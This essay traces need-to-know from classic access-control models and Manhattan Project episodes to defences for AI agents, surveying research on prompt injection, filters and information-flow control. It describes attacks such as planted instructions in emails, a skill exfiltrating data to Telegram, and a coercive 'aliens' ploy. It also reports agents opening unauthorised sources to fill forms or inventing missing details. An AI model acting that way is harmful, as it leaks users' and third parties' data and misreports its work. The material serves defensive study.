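Computer scientists have turned parts of need-to-know into rules that software can check. The simplest is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, list it among eight principles for designing secure systems. They give the example of an airline clerk who can book or cancel a seat for a passenger the clerk can name, but can't print the flight's passenger list. If the police want that list, they must ask someone with the authority to release it.

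Least privilege limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen password. But someone still has to work out what the job requires, and software can't easily check a person's reason for opening a particular file. Saltzer and Schroeder offer a partial answer they call a *prescript*, a step that a user must complete before getting access, which gives a human the chance to judge the need. For example, a nurse might have to explain on a form why she wants to open a chart.

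The principle also doesn't control what happens after someone has read a file. Saltzer and Schroeder imagine a taxpayer who shows their income to an adviser but doesn't want the adviser to pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. In 1975 few computer systems could impose such a condition.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had proposed a way to do so for military computers in 1973. In their model, every user and every file has a label made up of a level, such as secret, and a set of compartments. One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments:

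$$(l_1, C_1) \succeq (l_2, C_2) \iff l_1 \ge l_2 \ \text{ and } \ C_1 \supseteq C_2$$

A user may read a file only if the user's label dominates the file's, and may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the user's. An officer working under the label "secret, Normandy" can't read a top-secret file or a secret one about the Pacific, and she can't copy anything into an unclassified newsletter.

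The second rule was aimed at software, not at officers, who can leak a secret simply by telling someone. A program that an officer runs may contain hidden instructions to copy her secret files somewhere public, and the rule blocks the copy even though she has permission to read the files. An AI agent that follows instructions planted in an email poses much the same problem.

The drawback is that information can only move upwards. A general logged in at the secret level can't send an unclassified order for blankets, so real systems let people log in at a lower level or exempt certain trusted users and programs from the rule. Security then depends on those exceptions. The model also doesn't stop a junior clerk from adding false information to a top-secret file, because it allows writing upwards. And everyone with the right label can read everything under it, as Fuchs could.

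Fixed labels suit an army better than a consultancy, where an analyst may properly advise either of two rival banks but not both. In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash described a rule for this, the Chinese Wall, named after the barriers between departments in financial firms. They grouped rival companies into classes. If $H$ is the set of files an analyst has already opened, the analyst may open a new file $f$ only if

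$$\forall h \in H: \quad \text{company}(f) = \text{company}(h) \ \text{ or } \ \text{class}(f) \neq \text{class}(h)$$

An analyst who hasn't started work can open either Bank A's file or Bank B's. Once she opens Bank A's, she can't open Bank B's, though she can still open an oil company's. Her permissions therefore depend on which files she has already opened, so a fixed list can't express them.

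Information could still get round the wall, because she might write something about Bank A in the oil company's file, where a colleague who advises Bank B could read it. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule for writing that, in effect, stops anyone who can read two companies' confidential files from writing to either. This rule is safe but makes it hard to do much work. A firm with three rival banks as clients also needs at least three analysts. And somebody has to know which clients are rivals, and this can change overnight if one client decides to buy another.

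### The danger at Oak Ridge

None of these rules can determine what a job requires, and the Army misjudged this at Oak Ridge. Its officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never hold that much, so they saw no danger. They did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective. Feynman recalled that in water, a hundredth of that amount could start a reaction whose radiation would kill people nearby.

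The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered a safety problem at Oak Ridge only because he insisted on visiting. The plant kept getting its uranium measurements wrong, and he argued that written instructions would never fix the errors. On his visit he saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution, and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. He asked whether it would explode, which alarmed them, and the Army took their alarm as evidence that he shouldn't have told them anything.

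Los Alamos then sent Feynman to explain how to make the plant safe. A colonel wanted him to give the staff rules without the physics. Feynman replied that they couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them, and the colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The engineers then did their own calculations and redesigned the plant. Until Feynman's visit, the staff hadn't known enough to ask for the information, and the people keeping it secret couldn't see that the staff needed it because they didn't understand it well enough themselves.

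### Feynman and the computing staff

In Feynman's better-known story, young soldiers ran the laboratory's IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. Nobody had told them this, so to them the work was punching meaningless numbers into cards. Feynman got special permission to give them a lecture on what they were doing. He recalls a "complete transformation" in which they worked through the night without supervision and invented better methods.

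*The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021), a history from the same laboratory, confirms a large improvement but gives a different starting point.

| Account | Before the lecture | After the lecture | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months | 9 times |
| Archer | fewer than 1 a month | 12 problems in 4 months | more than 3 times |

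The lecture wasn't the only change. Faster multiplying machines had come into use in November 1944, and in January 1945 Feynman had replaced a supervisor who had become absorbed in playing with the machines. The staff also began running up to three problems at once, with a different colour of card for each, so that machines no longer stood idle. If running problems together tripled output by itself, that might explain nearly all of the gain on Archer's figures, but would leave another threefold gain to explain on Feynman's.

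The timing suggests that the lecture did more to raise output than the new supervisor or the new multipliers. Archer dates the lecture to about April 1945, after a month in which the group had finished nothing, and output jumped afterwards. Neither the supervisor nor the multipliers had produced such a jump by then, although reorganising a group can take a few months to raise output. The approaching bomb test also gave everyone a reason to hurry.

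The coloured cards are harder to classify. Archer counts them among the improvements that the staff found after they learned the purpose of their work. If that is right, the lecture was partly responsible. But the staff could have noticed idle machines without knowing that the work was for a bomb. John Johnston, who repaired the machines, had suggested the faster multipliers in May 1944, almost a year before the lecture. The lecture probably helped a good deal, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the other changes, and it doesn't account for the whole ninefold improvement.

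Johnston's arrival also shows that people can sometimes work around secrecy with little trouble. IBM couldn't send anyone to assemble the machines because the Army wouldn't say where they were going. But IBM named its best repairman, Johnston, who had already been drafted, and the Army posted him to Los Alamos. He arrived three days after the machines, and the first calculation began within a week of their delivery.

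### The 9/11 Commission and the turn to sharing

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that American agencies had held useful information before the attacks but failed to put it together. In January 2000 the National Security Agency had material that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, a future hijacker, but it hadn't distributed the material and nobody asked for it. In other cases agencies shared information only through a restricted channel, or someone asked for information and couldn't get it.

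The commission's main objection was that need-to-know requires someone to predict who will have a use for a piece of information. An analyst who has never heard of al Hazmi can't give a reason for seeing his file. The rule had produced a shortfall, meaning that people couldn't see information they needed. A shortfall is hard to notice because nobody complains about a report they don't know exists.

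The commission also blamed incentives. Officials risked prosecution or discipline for sharing too much but faced no penalty for sharing too little. It recommended separating the facts in each report from the details of how an agency had obtained them, so that many more people could see the facts. Anyone who wanted more could request it, access would depend on rules, and the system would record every query.

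It is unclear how much need-to-know contributed to the attacks. Al Hazmi's name stood out only in hindsight, and identifying him might not have stopped the plot. Official restrictions were also only part of the problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a study by the commission's own staff called it an oversimplification to blame the failure to share warnings in summer 2001 on Justice Department memos from 1995, as Attorney General John Ashcroft had done.

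Congress acted on much of the commission's advice. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a 2004 law created a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism centre, and required agencies to build an "Information Sharing Environment". President Bush appointed a manager for it in March 2006.

Opinion swung back towards need-to-know after large leaks. After Teixeira's in 2023, the Air Force promised to enforce it more strictly. Blaming the commission for his access would be unfair, because it had wanted rules on who could see the details and a record of every query. But a record helps only if somebody reads it, and nobody read the FBI's record of Robert Hanssen's searches for his own name.

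### When does it help to know the purpose?

Suppose a person has a probability $q$ of doing something useful with a piece of information, with benefit $b$, and a probability $p$ of leaking it, with harm $h$. Sharing it is worthwhile if

$$q \times b > p \times h$$

The colonel at Oak Ridge had an easy decision once he understood it, because the staff were certain to use the information and it could save their lives. They needed to know how neutrons behave in water but not how to build a bomb. In the al Hazmi case, the chance that any one analyst would use the information ($q$) was tiny, and nobody knew which analyst was likely to use it. The agency that holds a secret may also misjudge whether to share it, because it takes the blame for a leak while others get the benefit of sharing.

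Knowing the purpose of their work seems to help people most when they have to make choices their instructions don't cover. The engineers at Oak Ridge had to decide where to put boxes and valves in a plant that didn't exist yet. The punched-card staff had to decide what to do when they found an error halfway through a calculation, and worked out that they could redo only a small part of it. People can manage with knowing less about the purpose when each step is fixed. One woman who did calculations by hand at Los Alamos told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that she knew the work was connected with the war and might end it quickly, and that she didn't ask questions.

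Her account also suggests that people can know why their work matters without knowing the secrets involved. Teixeira's unit did not separate the two in its "know your why" briefings. A technician might repair a network more carefully after learning that pilots depend on it, without being told what the intelligence reports contain.

The same distinction applies to Priya's travel assistant. If she tells it in one sentence that she is giving a talk on Thursday morning, it can avoid a flight that lands that afternoon without reading her mailbox.

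## How can need-to-know be built into an agent system?

A sentence about her Thursday talk would help Priya's assistant choose a flight, but it wouldn't keep the assistant out of the rest of her 12,000 messages and files. That requires limits in the software, and engineers have proposed them for every stage of a task, from connecting an agent to making it forget what it read. Suppose Priya asks the assistant to book flights and a hotel for the Lisbon conference, then email the itinerary to her manager. Each design would handle that request differently, and most would take more of her time or make the assistant less reliable.

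### Needs that appear halfway through

Some of what the booking needs may become clear only once the assistant is working on it, which makes it hard to list everything in advance and block access to everything else. Priya could list the conference dates, the travel policy and her passport details, but the hotel might then ask for her company's tax number, or the organiser's latest email might move the event to Porto.

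Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the difficulty precisely. They call a task *data independent* if at least one fixed plan works whatever the data turn out to contain:

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} P(d) \neq \varnothing$$

Here $D$ is the set of possible states of the user's mail and files, and $P(d)$ is the set of plans that would complete the task in state $d$. Forwarding the three newest emails is data independent. Checking those emails for a meeting request and adding a calendar entry only if there is one is not data independent, so before reading the emails, nobody can list exactly what the task needs, only everything it might need, which is usually more.

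Phone apps avoid much of this problem because each app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can declare its permissions in advance. An agent gets a new job with every request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project, then to summarise the same issue. The first request needs write access to the comment box, and the second needs only read access. Wiping the agent's context between the two is safe but discards useful work. If the agent keeps its context, text that a stranger wrote in the issue might influence which permissions the system grants next.

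Ready-made add-ons for agents, called skills, raise the same difficulty. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, point out that sending a report to an outside address is proper if the user asked for it and excessive if the user wanted a summary on their own computer. To judge an action, they check whether the request permits it, then remove it and see whether the task still succeeds. Of 68,312 public skills, 6,590 took at least one action that failed these checks. One was supposed to chart a user's working hours, but its instructions also had the agent send the chart, network settings and a history of typed commands to a Telegram account. Attaching conditions to such actions made them 88.56% less frequent, and all the tasks in the evaluation still succeeded.

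### An account with an expiry date

Microsoft's July 2026 guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. The identity stays the same from job to job, but extra permissions last only as long as the job that needs them. Priya's assistant would normally be able to open only the travel policy. When she asked for the booking, it would gain access to her travel folder and that week's calendar, then lose both after sending the itinerary.

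Temporary access has to expire automatically, because otherwise it tends to become permanent. Microsoft also describes how an agent's permissions grow. A team gives the agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick. Later the team adds write access so the agent can fix the problems it finds, but doesn't reconsider the role.

The guidance includes no measurements. In Priya's case, the assistant would have access to far fewer documents, since her travel folder holds 300. But if the airline cancelled her flight the following week, the assistant couldn't look up the booking until somebody restored its access.

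### A filter at the door

Even the travel folder contains more than an airline should see. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early solution that divides the assistant in two. One model reads Priya's request and her stored information and picks out what the booking needs. A second model talks to the airline and has only that selection. The selecting model never sees the airline's messages, so they can't make it release more. If the airline asks for something outside the selection, the system can ask Priya.

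The researchers tested this on invented people, each described by 26 facts such as age, medication and favourite food. An outsider asked for facts that the task didn't require. When a single Gemini Ultra model held all the facts, it protected 94% of the private ones against plain questions. When the outsider claimed that aliens would attack Earth unless the model answered, protection fell to 45%. With the filter, protection was 97% under the same attack, and the researchers report only a small loss of usefulness. Gemini Ultra is long out of date and current models might resist this attack, although Hannah Fry's agent gave up its passwords in response to a story that wasn't much more plausible.

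This experiment shows why asking a model to be discreet is weaker than withholding the data. An instruction leaves the secret in the context window, where it stays safe only if the model judges every later question correctly. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a guard that refuses 99% of improper requests still lets an attacker exploit the other 1%, and that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a rule. In Li and Xu's tests, privacy instructions reduced needless disclosure, but much of it remained.

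Withholding offers a stronger guarantee, which follows from a standard result in information theory. Let $X$ be a secret the model didn't learn in training, $C$ everything in its context window, and $Y$ whatever it writes. If it produces $Y$ from $C$ alone, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;C)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. However cleverly someone questions the model, its answers can't reveal more about the secret than its context does. If nothing in the window bears on a colleague's cancer treatment, the model can't disclose it. The guarantee weakens if other items in the window hint at the secret, as the hotel booking, the bank call and the translated contracts hinted at a takeover. It also fails if the agent can fetch the secret later.

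The filter moves excess reading to a model with no outside contact but doesn't end it, because some model still has to look through Priya's information to choose what to pass on. Choosing among 26 tidy facts is also much easier than choosing among 12,000 messages.

In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further. In their design, a long-lived assistant remembers Priya's preferences but never deals with outsiders. For each job, the assistant starts a short-lived agent. A filter gives that agent only the data the job needs, and the system shuts the agent down afterwards. Other filters check what the agent exchanges with outside services and what it reports back. If an airline's website planted an instruction, the instruction should be lost when the system shuts down the agent that read it.

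They tested the design with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work, which can also plant malicious instructions in what the agent reads. Without attacks, the agent completed an average of 82.0% of tasks, against 83.8% for an undefended agent. Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time, down from about 44% for the undefended agent. The paper's text gives this last figure as 58.84%, but its detailed results show that 58.84% is the share of tasks completed under attack. A cruder defence, which stopped work whenever a detector flagged a possible attack, completed only about 37% of ordinary tasks.

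The average loss was small, but completion of office tasks fell from 77.5% to 70%. The test also used one style of attack and didn't measure how much unnecessary data the short-lived agents received. A filter could do well on the test and still pass Priya's whole travel history to an agent that needed only one passport number.

### Pricing access and hiding functions

Once the assistant has its data, it has to choose its steps. With *elastic least privilege*, proposed by Parkinson and colleagues, the agent starts with few permissions and borrows more for a limited time, drawing on a budget that refills. Reading might last up to an hour and writing up to 20 minutes. The agent can see what each permission would cost before asking for it, and it saves budget by giving permissions back early. The cost per minute is

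$$\rho = \frac{1}{1-\phi} \sum_g h_g w_g$$

For each borrowed permission $g$, the weight $w_g$ is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The surcharge $h_g$ starts at 1 and grows with repeated requests. The term $\phi$ is the fraction of three risk factors already present in the session: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a channel to the outside world.

Suppose Priya's assistant borrows permission to read her private calendar. That adds one ingredient, so the system charges 1.5 units a minute. If the assistant then also borrows permission to read an airline's website, it has two ingredients and two reading permissions, and the charge rises to 6 units a minute. Booking the flight would add the third ingredient, an outside channel. The system always refuses that combination, because a malicious page could make the assistant send private data out of the company.

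So the design would block an ordinary booking. Giving up the calendar permission wouldn't help, because the assistant has already read the calendar, and the restriction lasts until the system discards the session. Priya would have to approve an exception, or a trusted program would have to pass the dates and passport details to a fresh session. Parkinson and colleagues accept that legitimate work will sometimes need such exceptions.

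A small simulation illustrates the design but doesn't test it empirically. In it, a hijacked coding agent borrows access to eight private projects for between 11 and 18 minutes each but can't publish any of them. An agent with an honest repair job spends 93 units by reading first and requesting write access only when it needs it, instead of 240 by borrowing both read and write access for 20 minutes at the start. It is still unknown whether real models would respond to prices. The rerun of the 544 privilege scenarios is somewhat encouraging because labels and an instruction sharply reduced Qwen3.5-397B's over-privileged choices.

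A simpler option is to hide dangerous functions until the agent has a reason to use them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a system that shows the agent a function only if it lies on a low-risk route to the goal. A risky function also stays hidden until a trusted step has authorised it. The payment function would stay hidden until Priya confirmed the price, and the email function until the system had verified her manager's address.

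They tested this on 182 simulated tasks, using an agent designed to obey any planted instruction it could. When the agent could see all the functions, every attack succeeded. When it saw only the functions useful for its next step, regardless of risk, 25% succeeded. Hiding unauthorised functions cut this to zero, and the agent still completed every ordinary task. Seven real language models showed the same fall from 25% to zero, though they had to process about 17% more text per task. The identical results are not very impressive, because no model can call a function the system blocks, but they do show that the defence doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

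The protection depends on where the authorisation comes from. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that it would fail if an airline's email could mark a payment as confirmed. They also treat read-only functions as low risk. Their system could stop the assistant from emailing Priya's secrets to a stranger, but it would do much less to stop the assistant from reading them.

### Labels that travel with the data

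The remaining danger is that the agent sends information to the wrong recipient through a function it is allowed to use. Information-flow control labels each piece of data and checks the label before the data move. One kind of label records who may read the data, much as in Bell and LaPadula's military model, and another records whether the source is trustworthy. According to *SPA* (2026), Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, keeps both kinds of label for everything its planning model has seen and checks them before each function call.

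When the agent combines two items, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

$$\text{readers}(a \sqcup b) = \text{readers}(a) \cap \text{readers}(b)$$

All staff may read the travel policy, but only Priya and her colleague Tom may read Tom's message about his treatment. If both are in the assistant's context window, the system labels whatever the assistant writes next as readable only by Priya and Tom. The system then blocks the itinerary from going to Priya's manager, even if it doesn't mention Tom, because nobody can reliably trace which words in a model's output came from which source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, "label explosion", in which every item collects every label and the labels stop being useful.

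FIDES reduces this problem by withholding some text from the planning model. The hotel's confirmation email comes from outside the company, so FIDES stores its text and gives the planner only a name for it, such as "email 1 body". The planner can have the email function send "email 1 body" to the manager without reading it. If the planner needs information from the email, a separate model that can't call any functions reads it and returns an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A malicious email might produce the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't pass a new instruction to the planner.

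On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic GPT-4o agent, and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched off. When Costa and colleagues enforced the rules, no attack that they counted as genuine succeeded against either agent. However, the basic agent's average completion across the four kinds of task fell from about 84% to 42%. With the rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using o1, a model trained to reason at length.

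Hiding text also reduces task completion on its own. With the rules off, the paper's introduction reports a 6.3% drop, but its detailed GPT-4o results show average completion falling from about 84% to 61%. In this test FIDES hid untrusted text, but did not hide text merely because it was confidential. The planner could therefore still have read a trusted colleague's medical news, and the rules would have applied only when it tried to send something.

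CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, makes the separation earlier. As Christodorescu and colleagues explain, the agent first writes a program for the whole task, and ordinary security software can then check how data would move through it. Priya's program might find the conference dates, choose a flight, book it and email the result. The organiser's email could supply a date but couldn't add a step that sends her passport to somebody else. This works best when the steps are predictable. If the organiser emailed to say the conference had moved to Porto, a program written for Lisbon might have no suitable next step.

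*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups CaMeL with FIDES because both keep untrusted text away from the planning model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with a newer system in which the isolated model may still call functions that its labels allow. CaMeL and the newer system resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks with every model tested, even without enforcing their policies, so the test can't show how much the policies added.

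Newer work tries to recover some of the lost usefulness. *APPA* (2026) introduces a system that an organisation can adopt gradually, before it has labelled every function. The system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If the runs were independent, this result would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.23%, but only for attacks like those tested.

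*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that giving sensitive functions to particular agents can reduce the overall loss of usefulness. For example, Priya could have one agent handle her passport and private messages and another compare flights. The flight agent would never pick up the restrictive labels, so it could search the web freely.

### The blank field on the form

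The assistant has now reached the hotel's booking form, which requires a detail that isn't in the folder Priya provided. A person might leave the box blank or ask her, but an agent focused only on completing the form may look for the detail in places she didn't authorise. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens and how much information leaks.

The study used four tasks: a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical form. In each, the user gave the agent a summary that lacked one required item. The missing item was in account pages, files or other sources that the agent could open but the user hadn't authorised it to use. The imagined attacker ran the website and controlled only its form. The form's visible text suggested that extra details would reduce follow-up questions or help with coordination, and it contained no hidden commands.

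The leak happens in stages. As the agent searches for the missing item, everything it opens enters its context window. When it then reaches an optional box for more information, it has plenty of material to enter. Some of this may concern people who have never used the website, such as relatives or travel companions.

The researchers ran three agent programs with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ten times for each combination. When agents completed the form, they scored an average of 36.2% for revealing unnecessary information about the user, based on how many sensitive categories they revealed and how serious those were. They also revealed an average of 38.6% of other people's details.

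The missing item usually made matters worse. In the product return, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% for revealing the user's information when the summary was complete and 58.1% when one item was missing. But there were exceptions:

- In the job application, the missing item was an email address. Three models invented one in every run, so they leaked nothing and failed every time.
- In the travel booking, several models revealed more when the summary was *complete*. With nothing to search for, they followed the form's suggestions and filled in the optional boxes.

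Agents completed 83.3% of tasks and disclosed nothing unauthorised when the summary was complete and the form included no coaxing. Priya can improve her chances by supplying everything she can think of, but a website can always ask for something she didn't anticipate.

Cheong and colleagues then told the agents to respect least privilege. They tried softer instructions to avoid unnecessary sensitive sources, and stricter ones that named the permitted sources and required the agents to leave unavailable fields blank.

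| Instructions | Tasks completed | Completed with no unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% or 52.8% | 10.3% |
| Softer | 38.3% | 20.8% |
| Stricter | 29.8% | 23.3% |

Strict instructions more than doubled the share of tasks that agents completed privately, but agents given them failed seven in ten tasks. The paper gives two completion rates for agents without such instructions and doesn't reconcile them, but the increase holds on either figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed none of the travel booking tasks because they wrote entries such as "N/A" in required boxes. Some agents still opened the forbidden sources but kept the contents off the form. The paper states that disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks under the strict instructions, but its own rates imply about 22%, so the higher figure appears to include failed tasks.

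Checking the form just before submission worked better. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compared the completed form with the user's summary and cleared any optional field whose contents didn't come from the summary. In tests with three models, the score for revealing the user's information fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the score for revealing other people's details from 43.9% to 1.4%. Task completion stayed at 65.0% because the check never changed required fields.

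That exemption is also the check's main weakness. GPT-5.4 sometimes put an employer's name it wasn't authorised to share in a required box about work experience, and the check let it through. Since the website decides which boxes are required, a dishonest operator could mark the sensitive ones as required. A page can also capture text before anyone presses "submit", as ActiveProspect's software did when it recorded keystrokes on the insurance form. By the time the check runs, the agent has already read the sources it wasn't supposed to open. Asking Priya to approve the finished form would be just as late, and every box would already look properly filled in.

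Cheong and colleagues conclude that least privilege is necessary but not sufficient. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they applied least privilege only as an instruction and left the unauthorised sources open. Under least privilege as Saltzer and Schroeder define it, the agent would have had no permission to open them. That would have prevented the search, but the field would still have been blank, and some models would probably have invented an answer. An agent with narrow access therefore needs an easy way to ask for missing information, such as the question to the user in AirGapAgent.

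### After the booking

Once Priya's manager has the itinerary, the assistant needs no further access. But ending its permissions doesn't erase what it has already read. Zhang and Su's design erases the working copy by shutting down the short-lived agent, though any copies stored elsewhere remain.

Products that offer a "temporary" mode may keep data for longer than the name suggests. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documented settings of 30 AI products in October 2026. Perplexity's incognito conversations last 24 hours, Gemini's temporary chats 72 hours and Claude's incognito chats 30 days. Google also keeps the text developers exchange with Gemini through its programming interface for 55 days, to detect misuse. The review covered what companies promise in their documents, not whether they delete the data on schedule.

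Kochar and colleagues also built prototypes to show how software could avoid storing the data. Their travel planner normally saved each trip to the user's profile and kept a record of the conversation. With the privacy settings on, the server blocked both from being saved, and the user received the same itinerary. Another prototype could discard each session when it ended. The main drawback is that a user who had mentioned being vegetarian would have to say so again when asking about restaurants the next day.

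A third prototype researched a phone across eight publishers' websites. Publishers that honoured the user's preference stopped keeping records, but the AI provider's log hardly changed. Deletion works only if every company that handled the data takes part, and Priya may know the name of just one.

Clearing the memory also doesn't remove the agent. Kochar and colleagues treat whether it stays as a separate choice, and a user who wants it gone would have the system remove its access, its connections to other services and any jobs it has scheduled. Otherwise the assistant could still be checking Priya's mailbox for flight changes on Monday after forgetting her trip on Friday.

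## What should an organisation change in its meetings, channels and records?

Software can end an assistant's access on Friday only if somebody has told it that the assistant's work ends that day. Much of need-to-know depends on people remembering to do small tasks like this one. In 2025 and 2026, regulators and security agencies began describing such tasks for AI agents. They offered advice rather than test results, so the evidence for each practice comes mainly from past cases and experiments.

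The broadest advice comes from joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May 2026 with the NSA and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out an assistant that reads a finance manager's mail. Many companies already use such assistants, so they need ways to limit the risk.

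More detailed official guidance has yet to be published. NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agent identity drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November the project was still collecting comments and had no finished guide, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page calls AI "SI", for "Super Intelligence"). Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2026), plans guidance on agents during 2026/27.

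### Deciding which agents attend

At the start of a meeting, the host can check the participant list, ask whether anyone is running a note-taker, and remove any that the group doesn't want. The host should do this again whenever somebody leaves. In both the New Jersey dismissal and Alex Bilzerian's call with investors, a recorder reportedly stayed after a person left, and a second check might have caught it.

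The host has to ask aloud whether any AI note-takers are present, because some never appear on the participant list. Social Europe's *AI Note-Takers at Work* (2026) explains that others can synchronise with a calendar and join without anyone choosing to bring them that day.

After the Ontario breach, the hospital told staff to check the participant list for unapproved AI tools and remove any before discussing patients. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI bot sends confidential info to Ontario hospital patients* adds that the hospital set its firewall to block Otter.ai on its premises. The firewall would probably not have stopped this breach, because the physician had left the hospital and installed the program on his own device. Somebody checking the participant list could have stopped it if they had recognised the program's name.

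In April 2026, Spain's data-protection regulator, the AEPD, published advice on transcription. Inside Privacy's *Spain’s Supervisory Authority Issues New Guidance on AI‑Based Voice Transcription* summarises it as a warning not to treat transcription as a purely technical feature. The AEPD's *AI Voice Transcription (II)* requires the organiser to tell everyone about the recording before the session and to signal it throughout with a notice, light or regular tone. Where the organiser relies on consent, that consent covers only one session, and recording must stop automatically when the session ends.

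If people talk freely near a note-taker because they forget it is there, a regular tone might help by reminding them. Nobody seems to have tested this in real meetings, so the evidence for reminders is weaker than the evidence for checking who is present. An organiser can also avoid the problem by not recording. In its January advice, *AI voice transcription*, the regulator AEPD asks organisations to consider whether they need a transcript at all, and tells them to find out whether people at the supplier will listen to recordings to retrain the software.

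### When guests bring their own agents

A host can switch off the company's note-taker but has much less control over a visitor's. By September 2024, Derbyshire County Council in England had received several reports of outsiders forwarding meeting invitations to note-taking apps without permission. Its *Guidance on AI notetaker apps* (2024) notes that some people seemed to use the apps as a memory aid, and others to send them in their place.

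The information regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, OVIC (2025), requires outsiders meeting its staff to say at the start if they are using an AI tool, which tool it is and what will happen to its output. iTnews' *OVIC sets limits on GenAI tool use in external meetings* reports that when a tool is running in a sensitive meeting, staff may choose to "participate at a high level only". If a visitor records secretly, staff may ask for a copy of the minutes to check them.

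When a guest brings an agent to a meeting, staff can keep to general terms instead of removing the agent or ignoring it, much as some of Goffman's diners held back until the maid had left the room. The University of Waterloo's *Meeting Bots & AI Transcription Tools guidelines* are stricter and tell hosts to remove outside bots like any other uninvited attendee. They also warn that a follow-up email from a note-taking company may contain a link that asks for access to the recipient's calendar or mail. Someone who clicks it to read the minutes could give the guest's software ongoing access to their account.

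These rules mostly depend on guests being honest. NIST's project won't fix this soon, because *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) leaves outside agents from untrusted sources out of the project's first stage. A ban can also be hard on a guest who relies on notes, so the host could offer to send the company's own minutes.

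### Closed channels and a list of agents

No agent should be able to open a sensitive folder or chat channel until somebody adds that agent by name. The AEPD's *Agentic artificial intelligence* applies "need to know" to agents in this way. For each use, the organisation defines which files and services an agent may open, then makes sure that the restriction works. The Copilot error with confidential mail shows why the second step matters.

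The AEPD also wants organisations to catalogue their data first, which is difficult when they have years of emails, minutes and recordings. A company could start with the few channels where a leak would do the most harm, such as those for lawsuits, staff complaints and takeovers.

The admission list for each channel should include agents as well as people, and record an owner, a purpose and an end date for every agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend that organisations keep a central register of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that aren't on it. That comparison would help the many IT departments that don't know how many agents they have.

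An admission list can't distinguish Priya from her AI assistant if both use her password. NIST's *Back to the Future* notes that people commonly give agents their own logins, and recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to whoever operates it. The BIGOT list shows that a large organisation can run an admission list under pressure, but it doesn't show how much the list contributed to secrecy. There is no comparable trial with agents.

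An organisation should use separate agents, or at least separate memories, for matters that must be kept apart. The AEPD gives the example of a customer-service agent that stores every case in one memory, so a customer might use a cleverly worded request to extract details of somebody else's case. It suggests dividing memory by purpose, case or user. Separate agents also avoid the problem, which Booth and colleagues raise but do not solve, of deciding whether a user may see an answer that an agent has put together from several sources.

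Research on agents that revealed other users' records gives moderate support for using separate agents rather than shared ones. The support would be stronger if someone had compared the two in a working office. Separation fails when a person copies an answer from one agent into another.

The AEPD's "Rule of 2" is a quick check for each agent. Without extra safeguards, an agent may do no more than two of these three things: read material that nobody has checked, open sensitive information, and act without human supervision. An agent that reads incoming email, searches private files and replies automatically fails the check. It would pass if a person approved each reply. The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum, because an agent can pass and still read far more than it needs.

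### Keeping a record and closing the matter

The organisation should record what each agent opened, when, for which task and on whose behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend logging what information an agent retrieved, preventing agents from changing the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. Robert Hanssen's searches for his own name are a reason to keep such a record and especially to read it.

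Agent logs are long and repetitive, which makes them hard to use. They can also become a new kind of surveillance, because an assistant's log is largely a record of what the employee using it did. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, suggests logging only what is essential, replacing names with codes and deleting entries after a set period.

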